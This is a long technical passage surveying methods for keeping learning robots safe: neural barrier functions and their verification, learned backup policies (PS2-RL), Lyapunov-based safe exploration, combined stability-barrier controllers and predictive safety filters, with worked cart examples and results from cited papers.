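A neural network can represent a barrier function for a robot with too many state variables for a grid. One training method samples many states and corrects the network wherever it marks a failed state as safe or no available action satisfies the barrier condition. Another, DeepReach, trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach needs a lot of data to locate the edge of the safe set when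 the dynamics are complex. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate values on problems with up to 80 variables.

A safety filter can fail even when its network is accurate on average. Jang and Xiao (2026) warn in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that a network can err in either direction, so some unsafe states look safe. Suppose a network overestimates the cart's h by 5 cm. At 2 m/s and 0.97 m from the wall, the true value is −0.03 m, but the network gives 0.02 m. The filter treats the state as safe, and the cart hits the wall at 0.35 m/s even under full braking. Jang and Xiao train their network so that the set it marks as safe grows towards the true safe set from the inside, and search for counterexamples during training.

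In *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) leave room for approximation error by requiring that from every safe state some action moves the robot inside the set by at least a fixed margin. A learned approximation then remains valid if its error is small enough. Their function takes both the state and the action as inputs, in a form that keeps the filter's calculation fast. They tested it on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, with known dynamics. To get the guarantee, an engineer still has to establish how large the error is.

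The most direct remedy is to prove that the trained network satisfies the barrier condition in every state. Testing samples can't prove this, because a bad state may lie between two good ones. General-purpose logic solvers can, but they slow down badly as networks grow. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the state space into small regions. In each region, they bound the network, its gradient and the robot's dynamics above and below with linear functions. If the worst case within these bounds satisfies the condition, so does the whole region. If even the best case fails, the network is not a valid barrier function. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the method splits the region in two and checks each half.

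On the easiest of six benchmarks, this method took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for the logic solver dReal. The method also verified networks that dReal could not verify within the time limit. The slowest check took 36 minutes and examined three million regions, so a large number of state variables remains a problem.

Some systems have a structure that greatly reduces the computation this check needs. In a *monotone* system, raising any state variable or input never lowers any later state variable. The cart is monotone if its position is measured towards the wall, because a cart that starts closer and faster stays closer and at least as fast under the same commands. If the unsafe states are also those beyond some upper limit, checking the worst corner of a region can be enough to verify the whole region. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification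 via Monotonicity*, used this to verify neural barriers for a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. They note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their largest results are not for robots.

### PS2-RL: learning the escape instead of the barrier

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) learn the backup policy. A mistake in this policy is much less serious than one in a learned barrier function, because the filter simulates the escape before relying on it. If the policy would crash from some state, the filter does not count that state as safe.

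PS2-RL starts with a provably safe base set, a small ellipsoid around a steady state such as hovering. A linear controller keeps the robot inside this ellipsoid without exceeding the motor limits.

The first training phase teaches the robot to return to this set. A run scores βᴺ if the robot arrives safely after N steps, and 0 if it fails or never arrives. With β = 0.99, arriving after 10 steps scores 0.90 and arriving after 50 steps scores 0.61. The best policy therefore returns safely whenever it can, and as quickly as possible. Speed matters because the filter simulates only a limited time ahead, and a state counts as safe only if the robot reaches the base set within that time.

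The second phase trains the policy for the actual task. The last layer of its network, the *control-invariant layer*, replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the backup barrier inequalities. The layer is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can account for these corrections when it adjusts the rest of the network.

Yun and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is safe from every starting state in the backup set, whatever the network outputs, even before training. They also prove that the layer does not reduce the range of policies that a network can approximate within the limits set by the backup policy. The policy may still miss the best safe behaviour if that behaviour passes through states from which the backup policy cannot recover.

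The method was tested on two simulated tasks whose target paths leave the safe set. In lane keeping, a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre while following a path that swung out to 2.5 m. In the other, a quadrotor with 10 state variables had to stay below a 3 m ceiling while following a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 m. The table gives the typical position error and the share of safe episodes, from 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

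| Method | Lane keeping: error, safe | Quadrotor: error, safe |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 0.53 m, 1.8% | 1.00 m, 47.3% |
| High penalty | 1.11 m, 100% | 1.14 m, 99.9% |
| Lagrangian | 0.52 m, 30.0% | 1.94 m, 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m, 64.2% | 10.62 m, 70.0% |
| Explicit barrier function | 1.75 m, 100% | 3.71 m, 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m, 97.8% | 1.99 m, 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m, 100% | 1.34 m, 100% |
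| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m, 100% | 0.59 m, 100% |

Learning the backup policy roughly halved the error in both tasks. Near the ceiling, the learned policy could recover the quadrotor from 69% of relevant states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed policy. In a separate lane-keeping test with a longer simulated escape, the learned safe set covered 98% of the safe set computed with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, on the cross-section that the team compared.

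The quadrotor's explicit barrier function was a high-order one, and its poor result shows a practical drawback of relative degree. Thrust affects height sooner than tilting does, so thrust appears first in the inequality. The filter could adjust only thrust, although a pilot near a ceiling would also tilt the drone.

The high penalty did surprisingly well. On the quadrotor it tracked the loop better than shielding or PS2-RL with the hand-designed backup, and its worst violation was 4 mm. But the low penalty failed in more than half of the quadrotor episodes, so the results depended heavily on the size of the penalty.

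When Yun and colleagues removed the control-invariant layer from the trained quadrotor policy, no episode was safe, because the policy had learned to rely on the layer. When they trained a policy without the layer and added it afterwards, every episode was safe but the tracking errors were 41–45% larger. The layer takes less than a millisecond per decision, even with two side walls as well as the ceiling.

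The guarantee requires deterministic dynamics that are known, either as equations or as a differentiable simulator. The simulations with 100% safety rates meet this condition, so they confirm that the method works as proved but do not show how it would perform in a gust or with an inaccurate mass. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and tests on real robots to future work.

### Choosing a method

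| Method | State variables | Knowledge needed | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking formula | No fixed limit | A deceleration the robot can always achieve | Safety within motor limits |
| High-order barrier | No fixed limit | Equations of motion | Safety, if the motors can deliver every required action |
| Hamilton-Jacobi on a grid | Usually fewer than 6 | Equations and disturbance limits | The largest safe set, up to grid error |
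| Backup policy | 10 in PS2-RL | An accurate model, a backup policy and a base set | Safety wherever the simulated escape works |
| Neural barrier, unverified | Up to 80 in tests | A model or simulator | Nothing |
| Neural barrier, verified | Few, or thousands if monotone | A model, or a simulator if monotone | Safety throughout the verified set |

For a wheeled robot with dependable brakes, the braking formula is the natural first choice because an engineer can check it by hand. A grid suits a machine with few state variables but complicated dynamics. For anything larger, a backup policy is fairly easy to find if the robot can quickly reach a safe state, as a car can by pulling over or a drone by hovering. Finding one is harder for a humanoid in mid-stride, which may fall if it stops moving and so has to recover its balance first.

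## Learning inside a stability guarantee

A barrier function keeps a robot out of a region but doesn't require it to go anywhere. A drone drifting across an empty field at constant speed satisfies every barrier condition, but it isn't hovering. Machines that balance or hover also need *asymptotic stability*, which means that after a small disturbance, the robot stays near a target state and eventually returns to it. A policy's *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the policy brings the robot back to the target.

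*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety for a learning robot in terms of stability. In the paper's example, a self-driving car may try a new action only if it can then recover to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane.

### A quantity that always falls

A *Lyapunov function* W(x) is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. It behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still. Suppose that, under some policy, every step lowers it:

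W(next state) < W(x)

If this holds at every state with W(x) ≤ c except the target, and the dynamics are continuous, then the set of states with W(x) ≤ c, called a *level set*, lies inside the region of attraction. The robot cannot leave this set, because W would have to rise above c, and it moves toward the target because W keeps falling until it gets there. The engineer therefore has to check only one step from each state, without simulating the robot's whole future.

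Suppose the cart has to return to a mark on its track. Let p be its position to the right of the mark and v its velocity to the right. Once a second, the policy sets the acceleration to −0.5p − v. A second later, the cart's position and velocity are

p⁺ = 0.75p + 0.5v

v⁺ = −0.5p

A suitable Lyapunov function is W = p² + pv + v². In one step, W falls by 0.5625p² + 0.5pv + 0.75v², which is positive unless the cart is at rest on the mark. The table shows a cart that starts at rest 2 m from the mark.

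| Time | p (m) | v (m/s) | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 s | 1.50 | −1.00 | 1.75 |
| 2 s | 0.63 | −0.75 | 0.48 |
| 3 s | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| 4 s | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

These equations hold only while the policy commands no more than 2 m/s², the largest acceleration the motors can supply. Within the level set W ≤ c, the policy never commands an acceleration above √c, so the equations hold throughout W ≤ 4. That set is therefore a proven region of attraction. It includes every standing start within 2 m of the mark. A cart that starts in it never gets more than 2.31 m from the mark, so it would never hit a wall 2.5 m away.

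The choice of function matters. Suppose the cart is 2 m to the right of the mark and moving right at 1 m/s, and a second later it is 2 m to the right and moving left at 1 m/s. The simpler function p² + v² equals 5 both times, so it fails the test, while W falls from 7 to 3. The cart returns to the mark from this start, even though the start lies outside the set W ≤ 4. A level set often covers only part of the true region of attraction.

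### Expanding the region with data

The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues starts with a rough model of the robot, a Lyapunov function, and a policy that stabilises the robot in a small region around the target. A Gaussian process learns how the real dynamics differ from the rough model and gives a predicted next state and a standard deviation σ for any state and action. The theory assumes a multiplier β such that, with high probability, the true next state is within βσ of the prediction for all states and actions at once.

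The algorithm turns this into an upper bound on the next Lyapunov value:

U = W(predicted next state) + L βσ

L is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much W can change per unit of change in the state. For the cart, it is 4 within the level set. If the predicted state may be off by up to 0.1, the next value of W may be up to 0.4 higher than predicted.

A computer cannot test every state, so it tests a grid and adds a margin for the states in between. At each grid point the bound must satisfy

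U < W(x) − L′τ

where τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The constant L′ limits how quickly the one-step change in W can vary between neighbouring states, and it depends on W, the dynamics and the policy. For the cart it is 20, so a grid with τ = 0.01 needs a margin of 0.2.

In the second row of the table, W is 1.75 and the predicted next value is 0.48. The point passes only if the bound is below 1.55. If βσ is 0.1, the bound is 0.88 and the point passes, but if βσ is 0.3, the bound is 1.68 and the point fails, even though the predicted value is the same. Very close to the target, W is smaller than the margin and no prediction could pass, so the method treats a small set around the target as safe from the start.

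The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It adjusts the policy to lower the expected future cost, with a penalty on the amount by which U misses the condition.
2. It finds the largest c for which every grid point in the level set passes.
3. Among the states and actions that would keep the robot inside this level set, it picks the one with the most uncertain outcome, and the robot tries it.
4. It adds the measurement to the Gaussian process.

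The first step uses a fixed penalty weight, which has the weaknesses described earlier. But safety does not depend on choosing the weight well, because the second step checks the finished policy. If the update made the region smaller, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy.

An exploratory action in the third step may raise W, as long as U stays at or below c. Suppose the cart is at rest 1 m to the right of the mark, c is 4 and βσ is 0.05. Accelerating away from the mark at 0.8 m/s² would raise W from 1 to 3.72. U would be 3.92, which is below c, so the cart may try it. At 1 m/s², W would reach 4.75, which is above c, so it may not. After the experiment, the current policy brings the cart back. Each measurement reduces σ, which lets more grid points pass and the level set grow.

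Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated region of attraction always lies inside the true one and no experiment takes the robot out of the true region. After a finite number of measurements, the idealised algorithm also explores at least as much as an algorithm given, to within a chosen accuracy, the Lyapunov function's value at the next state throughout the safe set. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

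### The pendulum experiment and its assumptions

The team tested the practical algorithm on a simulated upright pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright beyond a certain angle. The rough model used too low a mass and left out friction, so the initial policy used too little torque and had a small region of attraction. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the estimated region was much larger and still inside the true one, control had improved markedly, and the pendulum had never fallen.

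The experiment used weaker confidence bounds than the theorem requires. The theoretical value of β made learning slow, so the team fixed it at 2. With that value, the bounds hold with high probability at each state separately, but not at every state at once. If errors are normally distributed, a two-standard-deviation interval misses the true value about one time in 20.

The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that the robot can observe its full state, and that we know valid limits on how irregular the model error can be. A gust of wind, for example, violates the first assumption. The method also needs an initial policy and a Lyapunov function. For many machines, a simple controller that works near the target is a good candidate for the policy, and the machine's physical energy is a good candidate for the Lyapunov function.

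The grid is the main obstacle to using the method on larger robots, as it is for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Covering the cart's level set with τ = 0.01 takes about 145,000 points, and checking two such carts together with the same margin would take about 170 billion. This check does not have to finish in real time, because the robot can keep using the last verified policy.

### What later work kept and changed

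Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how far this kind of exploration can go. Exploring a larger safe zone yields more data, which makes the model more accurate, and this in turn allows a larger safe zone. Their algorithm alternates between improving the zone and the model until neither can improve further. The robot must respect its constraints forever but does not have to return to a target. They also prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it provide information about the states outside, which is why such methods assume continuous dynamics. The algorithm violated no constraints on classic control tasks, though it only approximates the model update because computing it exactly is NP-hard.

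Vignola and colleagues, including Krause from the 2017 paper, replaced the stability requirement with a limit on expected cost. Their algorithm samples several possible dynamics models from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to meet the limit in all of them. This suits tasks without a single target state, but the robot must still start with a policy that is safe under every dynamics model initially considered plausible.

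Many other papers assume the dynamics are known and focus on proving that a neural policy is stable. The Lyapunov function is usually a second neural network and, like a neural barrier function, needs a separate proof after training.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) makes this proof easier by using a Lyapunov network made of flat pieces. The slope of W is constant within each piece, so the verifier can test the pieces separately and in parallel. For a two-joint arm with a neural controller, checking a finished Lyapunov function took 143 seconds, while two leading general-purpose verifiers did not finish within an hour. The team also proved that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

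In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train the controller and the certificate together and expand the training region as they go. The resulting regions of attraction were at least several times larger than those of earlier methods on most test systems. Verification took about four seconds for a pendulum, 21 hours for a cart balancing a pole and 58 hours for a partial result on a planar quadrotor.

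In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) prove a related property called *contraction*. In a contracting system, any two paths get closer together over time under a suitable measure of distance, so a drone can converge to a moving reference as well as to a fixed point. They trained a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in 644 seconds. The guarantee applies only while the drone stays in the verified region, and the method does not prove that it will stay there. Some simulated flights left the region and came back. The proof also leaves out limits on the control inputs.

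| System with a neural policy | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 2 | Proof of stability |
| Cart with pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Proof that the robot reaches a small set around the target |
| Two-joint arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | Proof of stability |
| Planar quadrotor (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Proof that it stays in a set, but not that it converges |
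| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | Proof of contraction while it stays in a region |
| Quadrotor (Li and colleagues) | 12 | No proof; over a million simulated flights converged |

Yarbrough and colleagues also certified a system with ten state variables, but it was an epidemic model with no controller. For the 12-variable quadrotor, a longer search often still found states where the decrease condition failed, even though every sampled flight converged.

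Some proofs about a robot cover only an approximation of it or a narrow range of conditions. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small neural network, so a proof applies to that approximation. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) includes wind, but the wind accelerates the quadrotor by at most 0.003 m/s², about 0.03% of gravity. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a verified controller, learned from data, for an iron ball held up by a magnet, a system with three state variables. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

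#### Certifying a policy that already exists

An engineer may already have a trained policy and want to know where it works. Discounting can prevent the policy's value function, here the expected discounted future cost J, from serving as a Lyapunov function, even though it seems a natural choice. A Lyapunov function must not increase as the system runs, but J can. If the current step costs r and the discount factor is γ, the next value is (J − r)/γ. With γ = 0.9, J = 10 and r = 0.5, J rises to about 10.6, although the robot may be doing well.

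Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, avoid this by training a network to predict an undiscounted sum of squared distances to the goal. They applied it to 39 policies that control orientation or position. They first had to correct the policies slightly, because ordinary training does not ensure that a robot stays at its goal after reaching it. If a motor is later found to be weak or misaligned, their method recomputes the region for the same policy, so an engineer can tell whether retraining is necessary. They verified the regions formally only for rotation about a single axis, and relied on sampling and searches for counterexamples in the other cases.

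*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) relaxes the decrease condition. W may rise temporarily if its weighted average over several future steps is low enough. The function p² + v² that failed for the cart passes such a test. From the starting state where it stayed at 5 after one step, it drops to 2 after the second.

### Combining stability with a barrier

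A robot often has to reach a target and avoid obstacles on the way. Ames and colleagues put both requirements into one quadratic program. When the robot chooses its action continuously, the Lyapunov condition limits the rate of change W′, which is linear in the action, just like the barrier condition. With nominal action k(x), the program can take this form:

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² + wδ²

subject to h′ ≥ −α(h) and W′ ≤ −cW + δ

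The required rate of decrease is now c. The extra variable δ allows W to fall more slowly than required, or even to rise, with a penalty weighted by w. The barrier condition cannot be relaxed in this way.

Ames and colleagues use cruise control to show why the Lyapunov and barrier conditions need different treatment. Suppose a car should drive at 30 m/s but is following another car at 25 m/s, at the minimum gap of two seconds. With W = (v − 30)² and c = 0.4, the Lyapunov condition requires an acceleration of at least 1 m/s², while the barrier condition forbids speeding up. If both were strict, the program would have no solution and the car would have no defined command. With δ relaxing the Lyapunov condition and a nominal acceleration of zero, the car stays at 25 m/s behind the other car.

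The program now penalizes violations of the stability condition but still enforces the safety condition as a limit. The penalty affects the result even when the two conditions don't conflict. If the other car leaves the lane, the program gives an acceleration of 0.99 m/s² instead of 1 when w is 1, and only 0.5 when w is 0.01. While δ is above zero, the original proof of convergence doesn't apply, and the robot may stop short of its target.

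Applying the two conditions one after the other can work badly. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated quadrotors with a 60-degree tilt limit and a Lyapunov condition. One version enforced the Lyapunov condition by scaling down the policy's torque between two tilt corrections. When the drone was far off course and needed torque to recover, the scaling removed nearly all of it. On a circular path not used in training, this version's average sideways error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.04 m when a single program enforced both conditions.

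The single program still did not guarantee the tilt limit. The drone had no violations on the training path from a normal start, but it rolled to almost 100 degrees when it started with a large offset. With a version that enforced only the tilt limits, it reached 69 degrees. The solver found a solution every time, but the program has no torque limits, so a solution may require more torque than the rotors can produce. This could have caused the violations, but Cesareo and colleagues attribute them to the large starting error and suggest including such starts in training.

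### Where a stability guarantee fits

This approach suits tasks that have a clear target and smooth dynamics, such as balancing a pole, hovering, pointing a satellite or following a planned path. It is most practical when the robot has few state variables, or when the engineer can separate a small balancing problem from the rest of the task.

Contact with the ground or with objects is much harder to handle. If moving a foot by 1 mm determines whether it lands in the current time step, and so changes its next speed by 1 m/s, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is at least 1,000, compared with 2 for the cart. If the other constants were the same as the cart's, the grid in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method would have to be about 400 times finer in every direction.

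For walking, the target is a repeating motion instead of a single state. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a Lyapunov function in the reward to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which converged from standing to a planned gait. This is good evidence that the function helps training, but including it in the reward does not certify the finished policy. *ContractionPPO* (2026) seeks a stronger result by training a four-legged robot's policy together with a contraction certificate.

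Open-ended tasks, such as tidying a kitchen, have no single state that the robot should keep returning to. A strict Lyapunov condition would pull the robot back to its starting pose whenever it reached for a plate. A small region of attraction can still give the robot somewhere safe to retreat to, like the base set in PS2-RL.

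## Checking each action ahead with a model

A robot with a small safe set can operate safely in a much larger region if it checks, before every action, that it can still get back to the set. The backup-based filters described earlier do this by simulating one fixed escape manoeuvre. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a *predictive safety filter* that searches for an escape instead, so it can find a way round an obstacle where a fixed manoeuvre would only brake.

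### Searching for a way back

At every step the filter solves a small planning problem:

minimise ‖u₀ − k(x)‖

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ), all states and actions within their limits, and x_N in S

Here k(x) is the nominal action, F is a model that predicts the next state, and x₀ is the robot's current state. The *horizon* N is the number of steps in the plan. The *terminal set* S, like a backup policy's base set, contains states from which a known controller can keep the robot safe for ever. The robot executes only the first action, u₀. The other actions show that an escape to S exists.

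The filter works as follows:

1. If some plan starts with the policy's action and ends in S, the filter passes that action on.
2. If no such plan exists, the filter finds the plan whose first action is closest to the policy's and executes that first action.
3. If there is no plan of N steps at all, the filter looks for a shorter one. The unused part of the last verified plan is always available.
4. If the robot reaches the end of that plan, it is in S, and the known controller takes over.

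The filter tries the full horizon again at every step, so the policy gets control back as soon as a new plan allows it.

### Half a second at a time

Suppose the cart's controller picks an action every half second and plans four steps, or two seconds, ahead. The terminal set is every state in which the cart stands still in front of the wall. The cart starts 3.5 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and its policy always proposes full acceleration.

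| Time | Distance | Speed | Proposed | Executed | Rest of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | −2, −2, 0 |
| 0.5 s | 2.75 m | 2.0 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² | −2, −2, −1 |
| 1.0 s | 1.63 m | 2.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | −2 m/s² | −2, −1, 0 |
| 1.5 s | 0.63 m | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | −2 m/s² | −1, 0, 0 |
| 2.0 s | 0.13 m | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | −1 m/s² | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2.5 s | 0 m | 0 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0, 0, 0 |

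The first proposal is safe, because the cart could still brake twice and stop 1.75 m from the wall. At 0.5 s, full acceleration would take the cart to 1.5 m at 3 m/s, where it would need 2.25 m to stop. The largest acceleration that still lets the cart stop in time is 1 m/s², so the filter applies that instead. After that, the only safe plan is the one the filter has already found, which stops the cart just as it touches the wall. A real cart would need some distance to spare.

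### Why a plan always remains

Suppose the filter has a verified plan. The robot executes the first action and, if the model is correct, reaches the plan's second state. The remaining actions still lead into the terminal set, but the plan is now one step too short. If the robot can always stay inside the terminal set, the filter can add an action that keeps it there, which for the cart means standing still for another half second. The plan is then full length again, and the same argument applies at every later step. A single verified plan at the start is therefore enough to keep the robot safe forever, whatever the policy proposes. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*.

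The 2018 filter requires slightly less of its terminal controller, which must keep the robot within its limits but may let it leave the terminal set temporarily. For example, a pendulum hanging almost straight down may swing slightly outside a set defined by its angle. A full-length plan may then not exist at some steps, so the algorithm can fall back on shorter ones.

The terminal set accounts for what happens after the horizon. If the cart looked only two steps ahead and checked only for collisions, it would accelerate fully at 0.5 s, because a second later it could still be 0.25 m from the wall. But it would be moving at 2 m/s by then, and would hit the wall at 1.7 m/s even under full braking.

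Adding the terminal set to this two-step filter would make it safe but very restrictive. The cart would have to be able to stop within one step after its next action, so it could never exceed 1 m/s, even 100 m from the wall. The filter would have to look five steps ahead to let the cart use its top speed of 4 m/s. If an engineer already knows the stopping distance at every speed, the terminal set can include every state with enough room to stop, and looking one step ahead is enough. Wabersich and colleagues note that any allowed resting state can serve as a terminal set, though a larger set usually restricts the robot less.

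### Planning with a learned model

With an imperfect model, the robot does not arrive exactly where the plan predicted, and the rest of the plan may no longer be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle this by making each plan keep a margin from the limits that grows with every step. As a fraction of the limit, the margin at step i is

εᵢ = ε(1 + s + s² + … + sⁱ⁻¹)

The number s, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step of feedback control. If s is 0.5, the margins are ε, 1.5ε, 1.75ε and so on, and they never reach 2ε. If s is close to 1, the margin grows by almost ε at every step.

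The growing margin preserves recursive feasibility. Step 5 of the old plan becomes step 4 of the new one, where the margin is smaller, and the difference leaves room for the error the robot has just made. The filter also allows plans only through states and actions where the model is sufficiently certain, so more plans become available as the robot collects data and the model improves.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. The model started with only a little data from near the hanging position. Each plan covered 20 steps of 0.05 seconds and had to end close to hanging. With ε = 0.02 and s ≈ 0.995, the upper limit fell from 185 degrees to 181 one step ahead and 149 ten steps ahead. After eight episodes, about 30 seconds of data, the pendulum swung upright without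 having broken a limit. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits.

Their theorem states that, for every margin, the filter keeps the robot safe with the chosen probability if the model error is small enough. It does not give an easy way to calculate how small the error must be, and the team chose the margin for the pendulum by running simulations. The experiment shows that the method can work, but the proof therefore does not cover the numbers used in it.

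A larger error than expected can leave the filter with no plan that stays within the limits. A common remedy is to allow plans that break the limits but penalize the violations. If the penalty is high enough, the filter chooses such a plan only when it has no alternative, for the same reason that a reward penalty on the excess over a limit can work. However, Wabersich and colleagues warn that the robot may then never return to the safe set. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) solved this problem by tightening the constraints slightly and using a control barrier function at the end of the plan. They proved that the total predicted violation then acts as a barrier function, so the filter steers the robot back to the safe set.

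#### Letting the planner do the task

The same method can replace the policy. In *learning-based model predictive control*, the robot improves its model from data, tightens the constraints to account for the model's uncertainty, and picks the plan with the best predicted task performance. Its plans therefore have to be good as well as safe. For a racing car, a safety filter only needs a plan for pulling over, but a predictive controller has to plan the race driving too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* adds that such a controller accounts for rewards only within its short horizon and may need too much computation to control a robot in real time.

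### From a wheeled loader to a walking robot

A neural network that predicts a machine's motion well may be too slow to use inside a search. Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, avoided this problem for a 23.2-ton construction machine that bends in the middle to steer. The loader has no sensors for its hydraulic pressures or current gear, so the team could not write accurate equations for it and instead trained a network on recordings from the machine. The network's root-mean-square speed error was 0.40 m/s when it predicted a run from the commands alone. When a controller corrected the speed of both the simulated loader and the real one, the two speeds differed by 0.19 m/s.

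The team used this network as a simulator to train a low-level controller, which sets the gear, engine and brakes 100 times a second to follow a speed command. With this controller, the loader responds to speed and steering commands much like a simple system with known equations. The filter plans with those equations four times a second and never runs the network. A conservative margin covers the equations' error.

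Most filters keep the action close to the policy's but don't return the robot to its path after intervening. Roullier and colleagues therefore also penalised plans in which the front or rear half of the loader strayed from the intended path. In simulation, the loader avoided every obstacle and stayed closer to its path than it did with existing filters. The full system also ran in real time on the actual loader and remained safe and precise under production conditions. The system's safety depends on the margin being large enough for every load and surface the loader encounters.

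The terminal set is hard to define for walking robots, because a robot in mid-stride cannot just stop. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that works without one, by changing where a Unitree Go2 quadruped puts its feet. Three times a second, the filter simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model. If it predicts a collision, it tries 512 alternatives in each of three rounds, on a single graphics card. The walking policy keeps running at 50 Hz in the meantime. Large penalties discourage collisions, and a learned value function estimates what happens after the fifth footstep.

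With the filter, the robot still touched an obstacle in about 30 time steps in a simulated space cluttered with objects such as phones, packages and cables. This was well below the number without a filter, and also lower than with a barrier function or a Hamilton-Jacobi filter. But those two filters modeled the robot as a unicycle, which leaves out its legs, so the difference may come from the model as much as from the method. The filter also reduced collisions on the real robot. It required the position and shape of every obstacle in advance.

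### Imagining failures during training

A robot can also use its model only during learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* describes an algorithm that trains several neural networks to predict the next state. The algorithm uses these networks to simulate ten steps from states the robot has visited, and penalises any predicted failure. The policy can then learn from many simulated failures and relatively few real ones.

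The required penalty follows from the same reasoning as before. A failed robot receives −C at every step for ever, and the paper proves that a policy with perfect predictions is safe if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where H is the longest time a doomed robot can take to fail, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106. Added up over all future steps, that equals a single penalty of about 10.6, close to the 13 that the formula of Massiani and colleagues gives for the same case.

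A second theorem allows for imperfect predictions. The model must give a set of possible next states that always contains the real one, and the algorithm must value each action by the worst state in its set. The policy then acts safely wherever at least one action has a high enough worst-case value. Using the worst case seemed to make the robot too cautious to explore, so the practical algorithm averages over the networks' predictions instead and loses the guarantee.

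In four simulated tasks, including running without falling over, the algorithm earned about as much reward as model-free methods, or more, and had far fewer safety violations. Some violations still occurred and, as with other penalties, nothing checks the finished policy's actions. The method is therefore a good way to reduce crashes during learning, but it can't replace a filter when even one crash is unacceptable.

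### Prediction compared with barrier functions

Wabersich and colleagues applied both kinds of filter to their 2 kg pendulum. The barrier function's safe set covered about 19% of the combinations of angle and speed within the limits. A predictive filter with a horizon of 20 steps (one second) could use almost all the viable states, or about half of the combinations. It also changed the commands less than any other practical filter they tested, but with a horizon of two steps, it changed them the most.

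The predictive filter had a larger safe set but needed several orders of magnitude more computation than the barrier filter. A filter that plans slowly, like the loader's, also has to keep the robot safe between plans.

A predictive filter usually takes less preparation because the engineer needs only a model and a small terminal set, not a barrier function that works everywhere. Constraints can also change while the robot is running, because the filter uses the current constraints each time it plans. Disturbances are harder to prepare for, because a basic predictive filter does not automatically steer the robot back towards the safe set as a barrier condition does.

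Neither method comes close to an ideal filter that knows every future command. In the pendulum test, such a filter overrode the commands for the first 1.8 seconds and then never needed to intervene again. The practical filters had to react to each harmful command as it arrived.

Engineers can combine a predictive planner that runs slowly with a barrier filter that runs quickly. Wabersich and colleagues describe a quadruped that uses barrier constraints at both levels to place its feet safely.

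### Putting the barrier inside the plan

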